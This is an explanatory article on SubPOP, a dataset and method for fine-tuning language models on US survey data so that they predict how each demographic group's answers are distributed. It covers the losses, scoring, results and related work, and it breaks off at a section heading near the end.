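# SubPOP: fine-tuning language models on survey data to predict opinion distributions

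## Why predict how a group's opinions are spread

SubPOP (Subpopulation-level Public Opinion Prediction) is a dataset of 3,362 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys, with answers broken down by demographic and political group. Joseph Suh, Erfan Jahanparast, Suhong Moon, Minwoo Kang and Serina Chang, all at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in February 2025 along with language models trained on it, and presented the work that July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Vienna. Given a description of a group and a survey question, the models predict what share of the group picks each answer. Their paper, *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, reports that this training narrowed the gap between predicted and real answers by up to 46% compared with earlier methods.

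A group's opinion distribution is the share of the group that picks each answer to a survey question. It matters because two groups can have the same most popular answer but different opinions overall. For example, one survey question asks how likely it is these days that a woman will miss out on a job or promotion while an equally or less qualified man gets one. People can choose "very likely", "somewhat likely", "not very likely" or "very unlikely", or refuse to answer. In an invented example, 45% of one group says "somewhat likely" and 40% says "very likely". In another group, 45% also says "somewhat likely", but only 5% says "very likely", 40% says "not very likely" and 10% says "very unlikely". "Somewhat likely" is the most popular answer in both groups, but 85% of the first group says this kind of discrimination is likely, compared with half of the second.

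A prediction of only the top answer cannot distinguish these groups. Scoring such predictions as right or wrong also ignores the size of the error. If the top answer is "somewhat likely", predicting "very likely" is a smaller error than predicting "very unlikely", but both count as wrong.

### Reading a distribution from a language model

A language model computes, for any stretch of text, the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To get survey answers out of it, researchers write the survey into the text. In the format that Suh and colleagues use, the prompt opens with a background question, such as which part of the United States the respondent lives in, with the answer already filled in. An instruction to keep that answer in mind follows, then the survey question with its options lettered A, B, C and so on, and finally the word "Answer:". The next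 token should be a letter. The probabilities of the letters at that point, rescaled so that they add up to one, are the predicted distribution:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{\ell_a}}{\sum_b e^{\ell_b}}$$

Here ℓ_a is the log of the probability the model assigns to letter *a*, and the sum runs over all the available letters.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, the study that SubPOP builds on, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) prompted an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to answer as a Democrat and asked how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence. The log-probabilities were −0.6 for "a great deal", −0.8 for "a fair amount", −13.4 for "not too much" and −14.8 for "not at all". These correspond to probabilities of about 55% and 45% for the top two answers, and less than two in a million for each of the others. A single pass through the model gives the whole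 distribution, so there is no need to ask the question hundreds of times and count the answers.

Other methods are to count sampled answers or to ask the model to write out the percentages. These methods can give different results for the same model, and Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn against treating them as interchangeable. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared letter probabilities with written percentages in three instruction-tuned models prompted to predict the opinions of particular countries. The two methods ranked different answers first on 37% of the questions.

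Letter probabilities also have weaknesses. Models tend to favour options in certain positions regardless of the options' content, and some companies' systems don't provide the probabilities. Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) found in *Population Fidelity* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra provides no usable letter probabilities when its reasoning is switched on. Suh and colleagues avoided the access problem by using Llama and Mistral models, whose weights anyone can download.

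### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. An instruction-tuned model, such as a chatbot, is a base model trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Instruction tuning is one kind of fine-tuning, and training on survey results is another.

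In theory, base models should be better than instruction-tuned models at reproducing a spread of opinion. If people on the internet give one answer to a question three times as often as another, a base model minimises its training error by making that answer three times as probable. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that instruction tuning lacks this property. They compared several models before and after instruction tuning, and almost all were further from the human distributions afterwards. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance from US answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.

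Suh and colleagues saw the same thing in the smaller 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using a different distance on which lower is again better. When prompted to answer as a group, the base model scored 0.173 and the chat version scored 0.308. Giving every option the same probability scored 0.178. The chat model did much worse than this uniform prediction because it concentrated its probability on a single letter. The base model was only slightly better than the uniform prediction, which is a large part of the case for training it further.

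*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) provides the best evidence that instruction tuning itself causes this collapse. Jang and colleagues gave models an explicit target, such as answering A 70% of the time and B 30%, and measured how far 200 answers fell from it. In OLMo-2, a family whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage of training, the average error grew at each stage after base training, from 0.236 to 0.442. More training on ordinary text and code did not cause a similar increase in another model, Qwen2.5. When Jang and colleagues added fractions of the weight change from instruction tuning to the base model, larger fractions produced larger errors. These results strongly suggest that instruction tuning is responsible, though the base models were far from perfect and also failed on the more complicated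 targets.

Instruction tuning damages a model's ability to produce varied answers, but much of the knowledge behind them survives. On 100 Pew survey questions, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer as a series of simulated people and, separately, state the distribution directly. The error was 0.46 with simulated people and 0.22 with the stated distribution. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 59 Pew questions about economics. Base models were better at answering as members of a group, while instruction-tuned models were usually better at estimating the group's percentages. The most accurate estimates came from Claude Opus 4.6, an instruction-tuned model. The argument for base models is therefore strong for anyone who reads letter probabilities or samples answers, as Suh and colleagues do, but weaker for someone who only wants an estimate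 and can ask a frontier model for one.

### The mismatch that prompting did not fix

Santurkar and colleagues built a benchmark called OpinionQA from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. It has 1,498 questions on subjects from abortion to automation. They compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the US public and 60 groups within it.

With no group in the prompt, most of the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. All 60 groups were closer to the overall public than any of the models was. Training on human feedback made OpenAI's models less representative. The base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views, whereas OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. Every model matched the opinions of people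 over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly.

The feedback-trained text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, and its approval rating for Joe Biden was above 99%. It would have scored well as a model of Democrats on a test that compared only top answers, even though it gave almost no probability to the views of Democrats who disagreed with the majority of their party.

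Santurkar and colleagues tried to fix this by telling the model which group to answer as, for 22 groups on 500 especially contentious questions. They described the group through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short self-description, or an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and kept whichever worked best on each question. Even though this rule favored the models, the gains were modest. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group in the prompt, but usually by a similar factor for every group, so the groups that a model had represented worst were still represented less well than others.

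Those models are now long out of date, but newer ones still have the same problem. Da Silva and colleagues tested a set of models that included GPT-5.6 Terra on four questions from the World Values Survey. They divided respondents into more than 600 narrow groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. On average, the models came fairly close to each group's answers, but predicting the same average distribution for every group did at least as well in 157 of 164 tests. The models' predictions barely reflected which groups resembled each other, with a median score of 0.06, where 1 is perfect.

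Grief-Albert and colleagues got a better result with six broad US groups, such as Republicans and people who call themselves very liberal. Base models recovered much of the pattern of differences between groups but shrank those differences to about 70% of their real size. Instruction-tuned models roughly doubled them, which closely resembles stereotyping. The most likely explanation for the discrepancy between the two studies is that party and ideology leave a much clearer trace in written text than being, for example, a married, employed woman of a certain age and education.

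Suh and colleagues kept the prompt simple and instead fine-tuned the model, which changes how it uses the information in the prompt. Surveys suit this because they record both who each respondent is and what they think, which internet text rarely does. Pollsters also weight their results so that the sample matches the population, which nobody does for the internet. Suh and colleagues tested the new models partly on the 500 contentious questions from OpinionQA, where prompting had helped so little.

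### What the predictions are for

Suh and colleagues want the models to help researchers in the early stages of designing a survey, and they say explicitly that the models are not a replacement for human participants. Researchers could use the models to try out draft questions, decide which groups to over-sample and test the analysis before collecting any data.

Over-sampling means recruiting more people from a group than its share of the population would supply. In one of the Pew polls behind OpinionQA, Muslims made up 0.7% of respondents. At that rate, a survey of 10,000 people would include about 70 Muslims, too few for precise estimates. How many more to recruit depends on how divided the group is. For a yes-or-no question on which a share *p* says yes, the number of interviews needed for a given margin of error is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). An evenly split group therefore needs nearly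 three times as many interviews as one that splits 90 to 10. Predicting the group's distribution of answers helps researchers decide how many people to recruit, while predicting only its top answer barely helps.

Analysts also need simulated answers with a realistic spread to test their weighting and tabulation code before a survey starts. If every simulated Republican gives the same answer, most of the table is empty and many mistakes in the code won't show up in the test.

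Mistakes also do fairly little harm in these uses. A bad prediction might lead a team to drop a good question or recruit the wrong people, which costs money, but the published figures still come from human respondents.

### Three kinds of pluralism

SubPOP also bears on a debate within AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and values. People disagree about values, so someone has to decide how a model should handle the disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model could be "pluralistic". Wu and Bodhwani illustrate all three with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets.

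Overton pluralism means the model presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. If asked about the streets, the model would present the cases for expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and leaving them as they are.

Steerable pluralism means that a model can faithfully take up a particular perspective on request. A user might tell it to put access for people with limited mobility first, and it would then reason consistently from that priority. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalisation as steerable pluralism, since personalisation steers a model towards one user's values. Instruction tuning seems to reduce steerability too. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) cites a finding that released instruction-tuned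 models are less steerable than their base models across a broad range of tasks.

Distributional pluralism means the model gives each answer as often as some reference population does. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model should give those answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time when asked many times.

These aims can conflict, and Sorensen and colleagues do not claim that each is always desirable. Overton pluralism can lead to false balance, and steering by broad categories can stereotype people. A distributionally pluralistic model will repeat harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are. It also needs a population to match, and it is far from obvious which one a general-purpose chatbot should use. For a customer-service bot, random variation in the answers would be a defect.

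SubPOP combines steerable and distributional pluralism. The prompt names a group, and the model has to reproduce how that group's answers are spread. In symbols, for a question *x*, an answer *y* and a group *g*, the goal is

$$P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x, g) \approx P_{\text{human}}(y \mid x, g)$$

Predicting opinions by group is important because a model can match a whole population while being wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, one 80% in favour of something and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups still correctly predicts 50% overall, but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

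Predicting a group's opinions may not be the same as aligning a model with the group. Suh and colleagues describe most work on pluralistic alignment as addressing a "similar yet different problem", since it mainly trains models on people's choices between pairs of model responses, while they train on survey results. But Sorensen and colleagues had already suggested survey data as a promising route to distributional pluralism, though they were unsure whether a model trained this way would do well on questions and subjects it had not seen. SubPOP's split between training and test questions lets researchers check this.

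## How the dataset, the training and the scoring work

SubPOP's training questions come from the American Trends Panel, a standing group of US adults whom Pew surveys about 20 times a year. Pew calls each survey a wave and publishes every respondent's answers and demographics, so anyone can work out how a particular group answered.

### From survey files to training examples

Suh and colleagues give their range as waves 61 to 132, although the 53 waves they list run from 68 to 131. They left out the waves that OpinionQA uses, two of which (82 and 92) fall inside the range. They also left out waves that lack the necessary background information, such as wave 63, which has no data on political ideology. The remaining waves date from roughly 2020 to 2023 and cover topics including the 2020 election, the pandemic, religion, online dating and podcasts.

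They then dropped questions with more than 10 answer options, questions whose answers Pew had redacted, and questions that depend on an earlier one, such as how strongly someone supports the party they just named. This left 3,229 questions, about 6.5 times as many as in the OpinionQA test set.

Many survey questions read oddly out of context, so Suh and colleagues had GPT-4o reword them. They instructed it to change as little as possible and leave the answer options alone, and gave it a few worked examples. In one, "A cross", followed by a general question about things people have for spiritual purposes, becomes "Do you have a cross for spiritual purposes?" People answered the original wording, so a rewrite that changed a question's meaning would pair it with the wrong data, but edits as small as the one in this example carry little risk.

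To turn individual answers into an opinion distribution, Suh and colleagues use Pew's respondent weights. If respondent *i* has weight *w* and gave answer *x*, the share of the group that picks answer *a* is

$$p_H(a) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, \mathbb{1}[x_i = a]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where the indicator 𝟙 is one if the respondent picked *a* and zero otherwise.

They calculated these shares for 22 groups. Each group has a single trait in common:

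| Trait | Groups |
|---|---|
| Region | Northeast, South |
| Education | less than high school, college graduate or more |
| Gender | male, female |
| Race or ethnicity | White, Black, Asian, Hispanic |
| Income | under $30,000, $100,000 or more |
| Party | Democrat, Republican |
| Ideology | liberal, moderate, conservative |
| Religion | Protestant, Jewish, Hindu, Muslim, atheist |

Multiplying 3,229 questions by 22 groups gives about 70,000 training examples. One respondent can count towards as many as eight groups, but no group combines traits, so the data has no separate figures for Black Republicans, for example. Every group supplies the same number of examples, so Hindus, who made up 0.9% of respondents in one wave, influence the training as much as Protestants, who made up 40.8%. This stops the large groups from dominating, but it also means training on some very noisy percentages.

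A test on OpinionQA would mean little if the training data contained the same questions, and Pew often repeats questions. Suh and colleagues therefore used an OpenAI embedding model to check for duplicates. The model turns each question into a list of numbers, and questions with similar meanings get similar lists. They read the pairs of training and OpinionQA questions with a similarity between 0.8 and 1 and found that a threshold of 0.87 caught every pair with the same meaning. They deliberately set the threshold low because they preferred flagging some harmless pairs to missing a duplicate.

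Even with this check, OpinionQA and the training data can still share subjects. Wave 36 in OpinionQA and wave 131 in the training data are both about gender and leadership. Wave 26 in OpinionQA, on guns, is a cleaner test because no training wave is about guns.

The other test set, SubPOP-Eval, has 133 questions from the 2022 General Social Survey, which NORC at the University of Chicago runs. The survey's respondents and question style differ from Pew's. Suh and colleagues applied the same exclusion rules and also removed questions whose answer follows directly from the group, such as asking Republicans which party they belong to. Their duplicate check compared the training questions only with OpinionQA, so some General Social Survey questions may closely resemble questions in the Pew data.

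### The prompt and the loss

The training examples use the same question-and-answer prompt as zero-shot prompting. For atheists and a question about the afterlife, it has these parts:

| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Background question | "What is your present religion, if any?", with 12 lettered options |
| Answer, already filled in | "I. Atheist" |
| Instruction | "Answer the following question keeping in mind your previous answers." |
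| Survey question | "Do you believe there is a life after death?" |
| Options | A. Yes, B. No, C. Refused |
| Ending | "Answer:" |

Training brings the model's probabilities for A, B and C closer to the shares of atheists who gave each answer. The loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_H \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_a p_H(a)\,\log\frac{p_H(a)}{p_\theta(a)}$$

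Here p_H(a) is the share of people who chose answer *a*, and p_θ(a) is the probability the model gives it. The loss is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Each training step lowers the model's score for answer letters with too much probability and raises it for those with too little, in proportion to the error.

KL divergence gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. Suh and colleagues use the forward direction, which weights each answer by the share of people who gave it. Suppose the human shares for four options are 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and a model puts 97% on the second option and 1% on each of the others. The forward divergence is 1.50. As the model moves its last 3% to the second option, the forward divergence grows without limit, while the reverse divergence, which weights each answer by the model's own probability, levels off at 0.92. A model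 trained in the reverse direction could therefore ignore 60% of the respondents and receive only a limited penalty.

The training takes little compute. Suh and colleagues keep the original weights fixed and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. For each weight matrix it modifies, the adapter learns a correction equal to the product of two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank, is 8. They adapt only the query and value matrices, which belong to the part of the model that draws information from earlier in the text. In Llama-2-7B, the adapter has about 4.2 million weights, less than 0.1% of the model. They tuned the learning rate and batch size for the three smaller models but not for Llama-3-70B, so tuning might improve its scores.

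### Scoring a prediction

KL divergence ignores the order of the options. If 70% of a group picks the first of four options and 10% picks each of the others, the predictions (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4) both have a KL divergence of 0.25. The second is worse because it moves 30% of the group to the opposite end of the scale instead of to the next option.

For testing, Suh and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the probability that has to move by how far it has to go. With ordered options there is a simple way to compute it. Add up the shares from the first option to each option *i*, which gives the cumulative share F(i), and sum the differences between the two sets of cumulative shares:

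$$W(p_H, p_\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| F_H(i) - F_\theta(i) \right|$$

Take the human shares of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 again, with two predictions:

| | Shares | Cumulative shares | KL divergence | Distance | Distance ÷ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 1 | | | |
| Prediction A | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1 | 0.098 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| Prediction B | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1 | 0.277 | 0.7 | 0.23 |

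For prediction A, the cumulative shares differ by 0.2 at the first option and 0.1 at the second, totaling 0.3. For prediction B, they differ by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, totaling 0.7. The last column shows these totals divided by three, the number of steps from the first option to the last, so that the worst possible score is 1 however many options a question has.

The formula that Suh and colleagues print doesn't divide by the number of steps, but their reported scores very probably do include this division. They take the metric from Santurkar and colleagues, who divide, as does *Group Preference Optimization* (2023), which tests another method on OpinionQA. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the divided version as the standard metric in the field. The size of the scores also suggests division. In the example above, a uniform prediction is 0.3 away from the human answers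 before division. The average for uniform predictions on OpinionQA is only 0.178, which without division would mean that most groups split almost evenly over the options. If the scores are divided, a score of 0.10 means that the average error is equivalent to moving everyone's answer by a tenth of the scale.

The answer "Refused" has no natural place on a scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". Santurkar and colleagues leave it out of the distance calculation and compare refusal rates separately. Suh and colleagues include it in the training loss because it is one of the lettered options, but they don't say how they handle it in scoring. The choice probably makes little difference to the human side of the comparison, since only about 1% refused in the three sample distributions they print, all for White respondents.

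Options such as "neither" matter more. In one of those samples, 47% said that being Asian neither helps nor hurts people's ability to get ahead. That option comes after "hurts a lot" in the list, so treating it as the next step along the scale would make it the most extreme answer. Santurkar and colleagues instead give a final option of this kind the average position of the others, which puts it in the middle.

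Suh and colleagues compare the models' scores with a uniform baseline and a lower bound. The uniform baseline is the score of a prediction that gives every answer the same probability. They call it an upper bound, although the Llama 2 chat model did worse before fine-tuning. The lower bound is an estimate of the error that would remain because surveys only reach a sample of people. To compute it, they draw a new sample of the same size from the original respondents, at random and with repeats allowed, and measure its distance from the original. They average this distance over 1,000 such samples. On OpinionQA the lower bound averages 0.031, but it ranges from 0.012 for White respondents to 0.089 for Muslims, because the results for small groups are less certain.

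A raw score therefore makes predictions for small groups look worse than they are. To compare groups fairly, Suh and colleagues also report the gap closed, the share of the distance between zero-shot prompting and the lower bound that fine-tuning removes:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{W_{\text{zero-shot}} - W_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{W_{\text{zero-shot}} - W_{\text{lower bound}}}$$

### Which design choices mattered

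Suh and colleagues tested several versions of the training on Llama-2-7B. Lower scores are better.

| Starting model | Training | OpinionQA | SubPOP-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none (zero-shot prompting) | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Base | top answer only | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| Base | 50 copies of each example | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| Base | 100 copies of each example | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Base | full distribution | 0.106 | 0.121 |
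| Chat | none (zero-shot prompting) | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Chat | full distribution | 0.109 | 0.148 |

The biggest difference by far is between training on only the top answer and training on anything that includes the minority answers. The top-answer version barely beats prompting on OpinionQA, which is unsurprising because a model that learned the top answers perfectly would put all its probability on one letter for each question.

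The versions with copies turn each example into 50 or 100 examples with one answer each, in proportion to the human shares. If 45% of a group picks B, 45 of the 100 copies have B as the answer. This should teach the model almost the same thing as the full distribution, and the scores are very close. Suh and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the remaining difference is larger than rounding can explain. They put the rounding error at 0.01 for 50 copies and 0.005 for 100, and all four differences in the table are smaller. The better argument for using the full distribution is that it needs a fiftieth or a hundredth of the data.

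The choice of loss also made little difference to the score. Training directly on the Wasserstein distance gave about the same distance on held-out questions as training on KL divergence. SubPOP uses KL divergence because it doesn't require deciding the order of the options.

Fine-tuning brings the chat model almost level with the base model on OpinionQA, so it largely repairs the damage from instruction tuning for questions in Pew's style. On the General Social Survey, the chat model remains clearly worse, at 0.148 against the base model's 0.121. Perhaps the repair depends more on the style of question than the base model's learning does, but a single small model is weak evidence for this.

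### Does fine-tuning restore variety?

A common objection to simulated respondents is that language models' answers vary too little. This is true of the Llama 2 chat model before fine-tuning, and Jang and colleagues traced the problem to instruction tuning. More survey data wouldn't help much if the lack of variety were inherent to language models.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, argue that it isn't inherent. They measure variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same question match:

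$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

A higher value means less variety. For human shares of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 it is 0.30, while for the collapsed model with 97% on one option it is 0.94. They prove that the difference between humans and a model can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence:

$$|C(p_H) - C(p_\theta)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_H \,\|\, p_\theta)}$$

The proof compares pairs of independent answers, drawn either from the humans or from the model. The probability that the two answers in a pair match can't differ between the two sources by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs, which is the largest difference in probability for any event. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between those distributions. The divergence for pairs is twice the divergence for single answers, so the match probabilities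 differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence for single answers.

Suh and colleagues train the model to minimise the quantity under the square root. Wherever training brings this loss close to zero, the variety of the model's answers must come close to the human level.

The bound is loose for larger errors. Prediction A above has a KL divergence of 0.098, which allows a difference of up to 0.31. Matching the human level of variety is much easier than matching human opinions. Predictions A and B both have exactly the right variety because they contain the same four numbers as the human shares in a different order, but B gets the group's opinions badly wrong.

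Skobelev and colleagues also fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on individual answers from the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Before training, two answers from the same model were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely to match as two human answers for three of the models. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to the human level. A small amount of training raised its ratio to 2.2 on the General Social Survey, but training on more data brought it back down. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the median ratio was within 10% of the human level for every model on every survey.

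The predictions also became more accurate. The median share of probability on the wrong answers fell from between 32% and 76% to between 6% and 11%. Variety stayed close to the human level when the models were compared with respondents left out of the training, but those respondents were answering questions that the models had already trained on. The results are therefore good evidence that a lack of variety can be fixed, but much weaker evidence that the fix carries over to new questions, as a survey designer would need.

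### The same method applied to countries

Cao, Liu and colleagues independently developed almost the same method at the same time in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025). They also read the probabilities of the answer letters, minimise the forward KL divergence and train a LoRA adapter. Their groups are whole countries, and their data come from the 2017–2022 World Values Survey. They trained seven models on 46 countries and tested them on other countries, on questions about other subjects, and on a separate Pew survey.

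Fine-tuning helped all seven models. For the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, the average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.136 to 0.067. Answers to new questions were harder to predict than answers to familiar questions in new countries, with distances of about 0.073 and 0.057 respectively.

Some of Cao and colleagues' design tests came out differently from Suh and colleagues'. KL divergence was clearly better than the Wasserstein distance as a training loss, whereas Suh and colleagues found little difference. This is probably because Cao and colleagues scored the comparison with a measure related to KL divergence that also ignores the order of the options, which put the model trained on the Wasserstein distance at a disadvantage. Their instruction-tuned Llama 3 also finished ahead of the base version, at 0.067 against 0.075 (lower is better), although it was well behind before fine-tuning.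 They didn't test the base version on the separate Pew survey, and the Llama 2 chat model fell behind when the survey changed. So the case for starting from a base model is weaker after fine-tuning than before it.

As a control, Cao and colleagues also replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one and scored the prediction against the original country. The fine-tuned Llama 3 scored 0.076 with the wrong country, compared with 0.067 with the right one and 0.136 before training, so almost 90% of the improvement remained. Most of what this model learned was how people answer such questions in general, and only a small part was specific to the country.

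Answers also vary between groups, not just within them. A model could predict a realistic spread of answers for each country and still predict nearly the same spread for all of them. In all the models that Cao and colleagues examined for this, answers varied less from country to country than human answers did, and fine-tuning didn't eliminate the difference.

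## How well the fine-tuned models predict

Suh and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on SubPOP-Train and tested them on OpinionQA and SubPOP-Eval. All four became clearly more accurate on both. The scores in the table are Wasserstein distances averaged over all questions and the 22 groups, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of the zero-shot error that fine-tuning removed.

| Test set | Model | Uniform baseline | Zero-shot prompting | Fine-tuned | Lower bound | Error removed |
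|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Llama-2-7B | 0.178 | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.031 | 39% |
| OpinionQA | Llama-2-13B | 0.178 | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.031 | 40% |
| OpinionQA | Mistral-7B | 0.178 | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.031 | 37% |
| OpinionQA | Llama-3-70B | 0.178 | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 32% |
| SubPOP-Eval | Llama-2-7B | 0.208 | 0.206 | 0.121 | 0.033 | 41% |
| SubPOP-Eval | Llama-2-13B | 0.208 | 0.196 | 0.113 | 0.033 | 42% |
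| SubPOP-Eval | Mistral-7B | 0.208 | 0.187 | 0.115 | 0.033 | 39% |
| SubPOP-Eval | Llama-3-70B | 0.208 | 0.160 | 0.096 | 0.033 | 40% |

Suh and colleagues report a reduction on OpinionQA of 32% to 46% compared with the best alternative method, and they kept "up to 46%" in the abstract of the conference version. The scores above show a reduction of only 32% to 40%. The 46% figure may come from a different measure, since fine-tuning Llama-2-7B closed an average of 46.7% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and the lower bound.

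The remaining error is substantial. A score of 0.10 is about three times the lower bound, and on a yes/no question it is an error of 10 percentage points. Model size makes little difference on OpinionQA, where Llama-3-70B is barely ahead of Mistral-7B, which has a tenth of the parameters. Size matters more on the General Social Survey questions in SubPOP-Eval, where Llama-3-70B scores 0.096 and Mistral-7B scores 0.115.

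### The methods that fine-tuning beat

Suh and colleagues also tested few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt. For each test question, they showed the model the five most similar training questions with the group's real answers, then asked it to write its prediction in JSON. Llama-2-7B scored 0.186 on OpinionQA this way, worse than the uniform baseline. Only Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B did better with the examples than without them, and only on SubPOP-Eval. On that dataset, fine-tuning reduced Mistral-7B's error by 34% relative to few-shot prompting, compared with 39% relative to prompting without examples.

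Suh and colleagues concede that the prompt format may partly explain the poor few-shot scores. Base models are not trained to follow formatting instructions, so this is a weak test of how much the examples help. It does not show whether a good instruction-tuned model could get much of the benefit of fine-tuning from survey data in its prompt.

The other competing method was Modular Pluralism (2024), which uses six models, each trained on text from a different community. All six answer the question, and GPT-3.5 picks the response that best fits the group and predicts a distribution from it. On OpinionQA, this method got the group's top answer wrong 55.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for zero-shot prompting. But it was much worse at predicting how the group's answers were distributed, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.285, far above the uniform baseline's.

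### Easier and harder topics

The gains from fine-tuning varied widely by topic. On Pew's questions about trust in science, fine-tuning cut Llama-2-7B's distance from 0.159 to 0.053, a reduction of two-thirds. On guns, it fell only from 0.191 to 0.145, or 24%. Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B also improved less than usual on guns, by 30% and 26%.

Familiarity with the topic probably explains some of the difference, since one training wave covers Covid, scientists and religion, and none covers guns. It can't explain all of it, because the three smaller models improved by only 31% to 39% on gender and leadership, which the training data does cover. Another problem with the gun questions is that some ask people why they own a gun. Presumably only gun owners answered these, but the prompt doesn't mention that the respondents own guns.

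### Results by group

For Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning closed between 38% and 54% of the gap for each of the 22 groups on OpinionQA. Muslims and Hindus gained least and liberals most. The fine-tuned model's raw error is much higher for Muslims (0.159) than for White respondents (0.097). Subtracting each group's lower bound, a rough correction for sampling error, leaves slightly less error for Muslims (0.070) than for White respondents (0.085).

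Gains varied more between groups for the largest model, Llama-3-70B. Its group scores imply that fine-tuning closed about 24% of the gap for Hindus and 57% for people with incomes under $30,000. So the even gains for Llama-2-7B may not be typical of the method.

Suh and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B on 23 groups that were absent from the training data, and it closed an average of 43.1% of the gap. The most informative of these are the age groups, because SubPOP-Train doesn't break down answers by age at all:

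| Group absent from training | Zero-shot prompting | Fine-tuned | Lower bound | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18–29 | 0.185 | 0.096 | 0.023 | 54.8% |
| Age 30–49 | 0.151 | 0.093 | 0.014 | 42.4% |
| Age 50–64 | 0.154 | 0.101 | 0.014 | 37.7% |
| Age 65 and over | 0.195 | 0.115 | 0.013 | 43.8% |
| Orthodox Christian | 0.221 | 0.180 | 0.083 | 29.8% |
| "Other" race | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.050 | 27.5% |

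The two weakest results are for Orthodox Christians and people whose race Pew records as "Other". Suh and colleagues suspect that "Other" is hard to predict because it combines people with very different backgrounds. The label also gives the model almost no information about them.

The SubPOP paper attributes the even gains across the trained groups to having the same number of examples for each one. But new groups, which had no examples, gained nearly as much as groups with over 3,000. This makes the paper's explanation hard to separate from a simpler possibility, that fine-tuning mostly teaches the model how Americans in general answer Pew's questions.

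### Does the group in the prompt matter?

If the model had only learned how Americans answer in general, changing the group in the prompt would make little difference. Suh and colleagues tested this by comparing the model's predictions for one group with the real answers of another, such as predictions for people who didn't finish high school with the answers of college graduates. They did this for every pair of education levels and averaged the distances over the OpinionQA questions.

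The further apart two groups are in education, the more their real opinions differ. A model that responds to the prompt should show the same pattern. When compared with one group's real answers, its predictions for a neighbouring group should be less wrong than its predictions for a distant one. Llama-2-7B showed this pattern clearly after fine-tuning but not before, even though it had trained on only two of the six education levels. The results were similar for age, party and ideology. For race, the model again did poorly on "Other".

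This is good evidence that the model uses the group in the prompt, but a correct ordering doesn't require very accurate predictions. If 60% of one group and 50% of another answer yes to a yes/no question, the groups are 0.10 apart, which is about the size of the average prediction error. Errors this large could easily hide the difference between two similar groups.

A model can be wrong about two groups and still predict the difference between them exactly, for example if it overestimates support by 10 points in both. Measuring how far the predictions are from the real answers can't distinguish this case from one where the errors go in opposite directions. Someone deciding which groups to over-sample would want to know how well the predicted differences match the real ones on each question.

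It is also unclear how much of the improvement depends on the group. In Cao and colleagues' similar experiment with countries, only a small part did.

### Future opinions and combined traits

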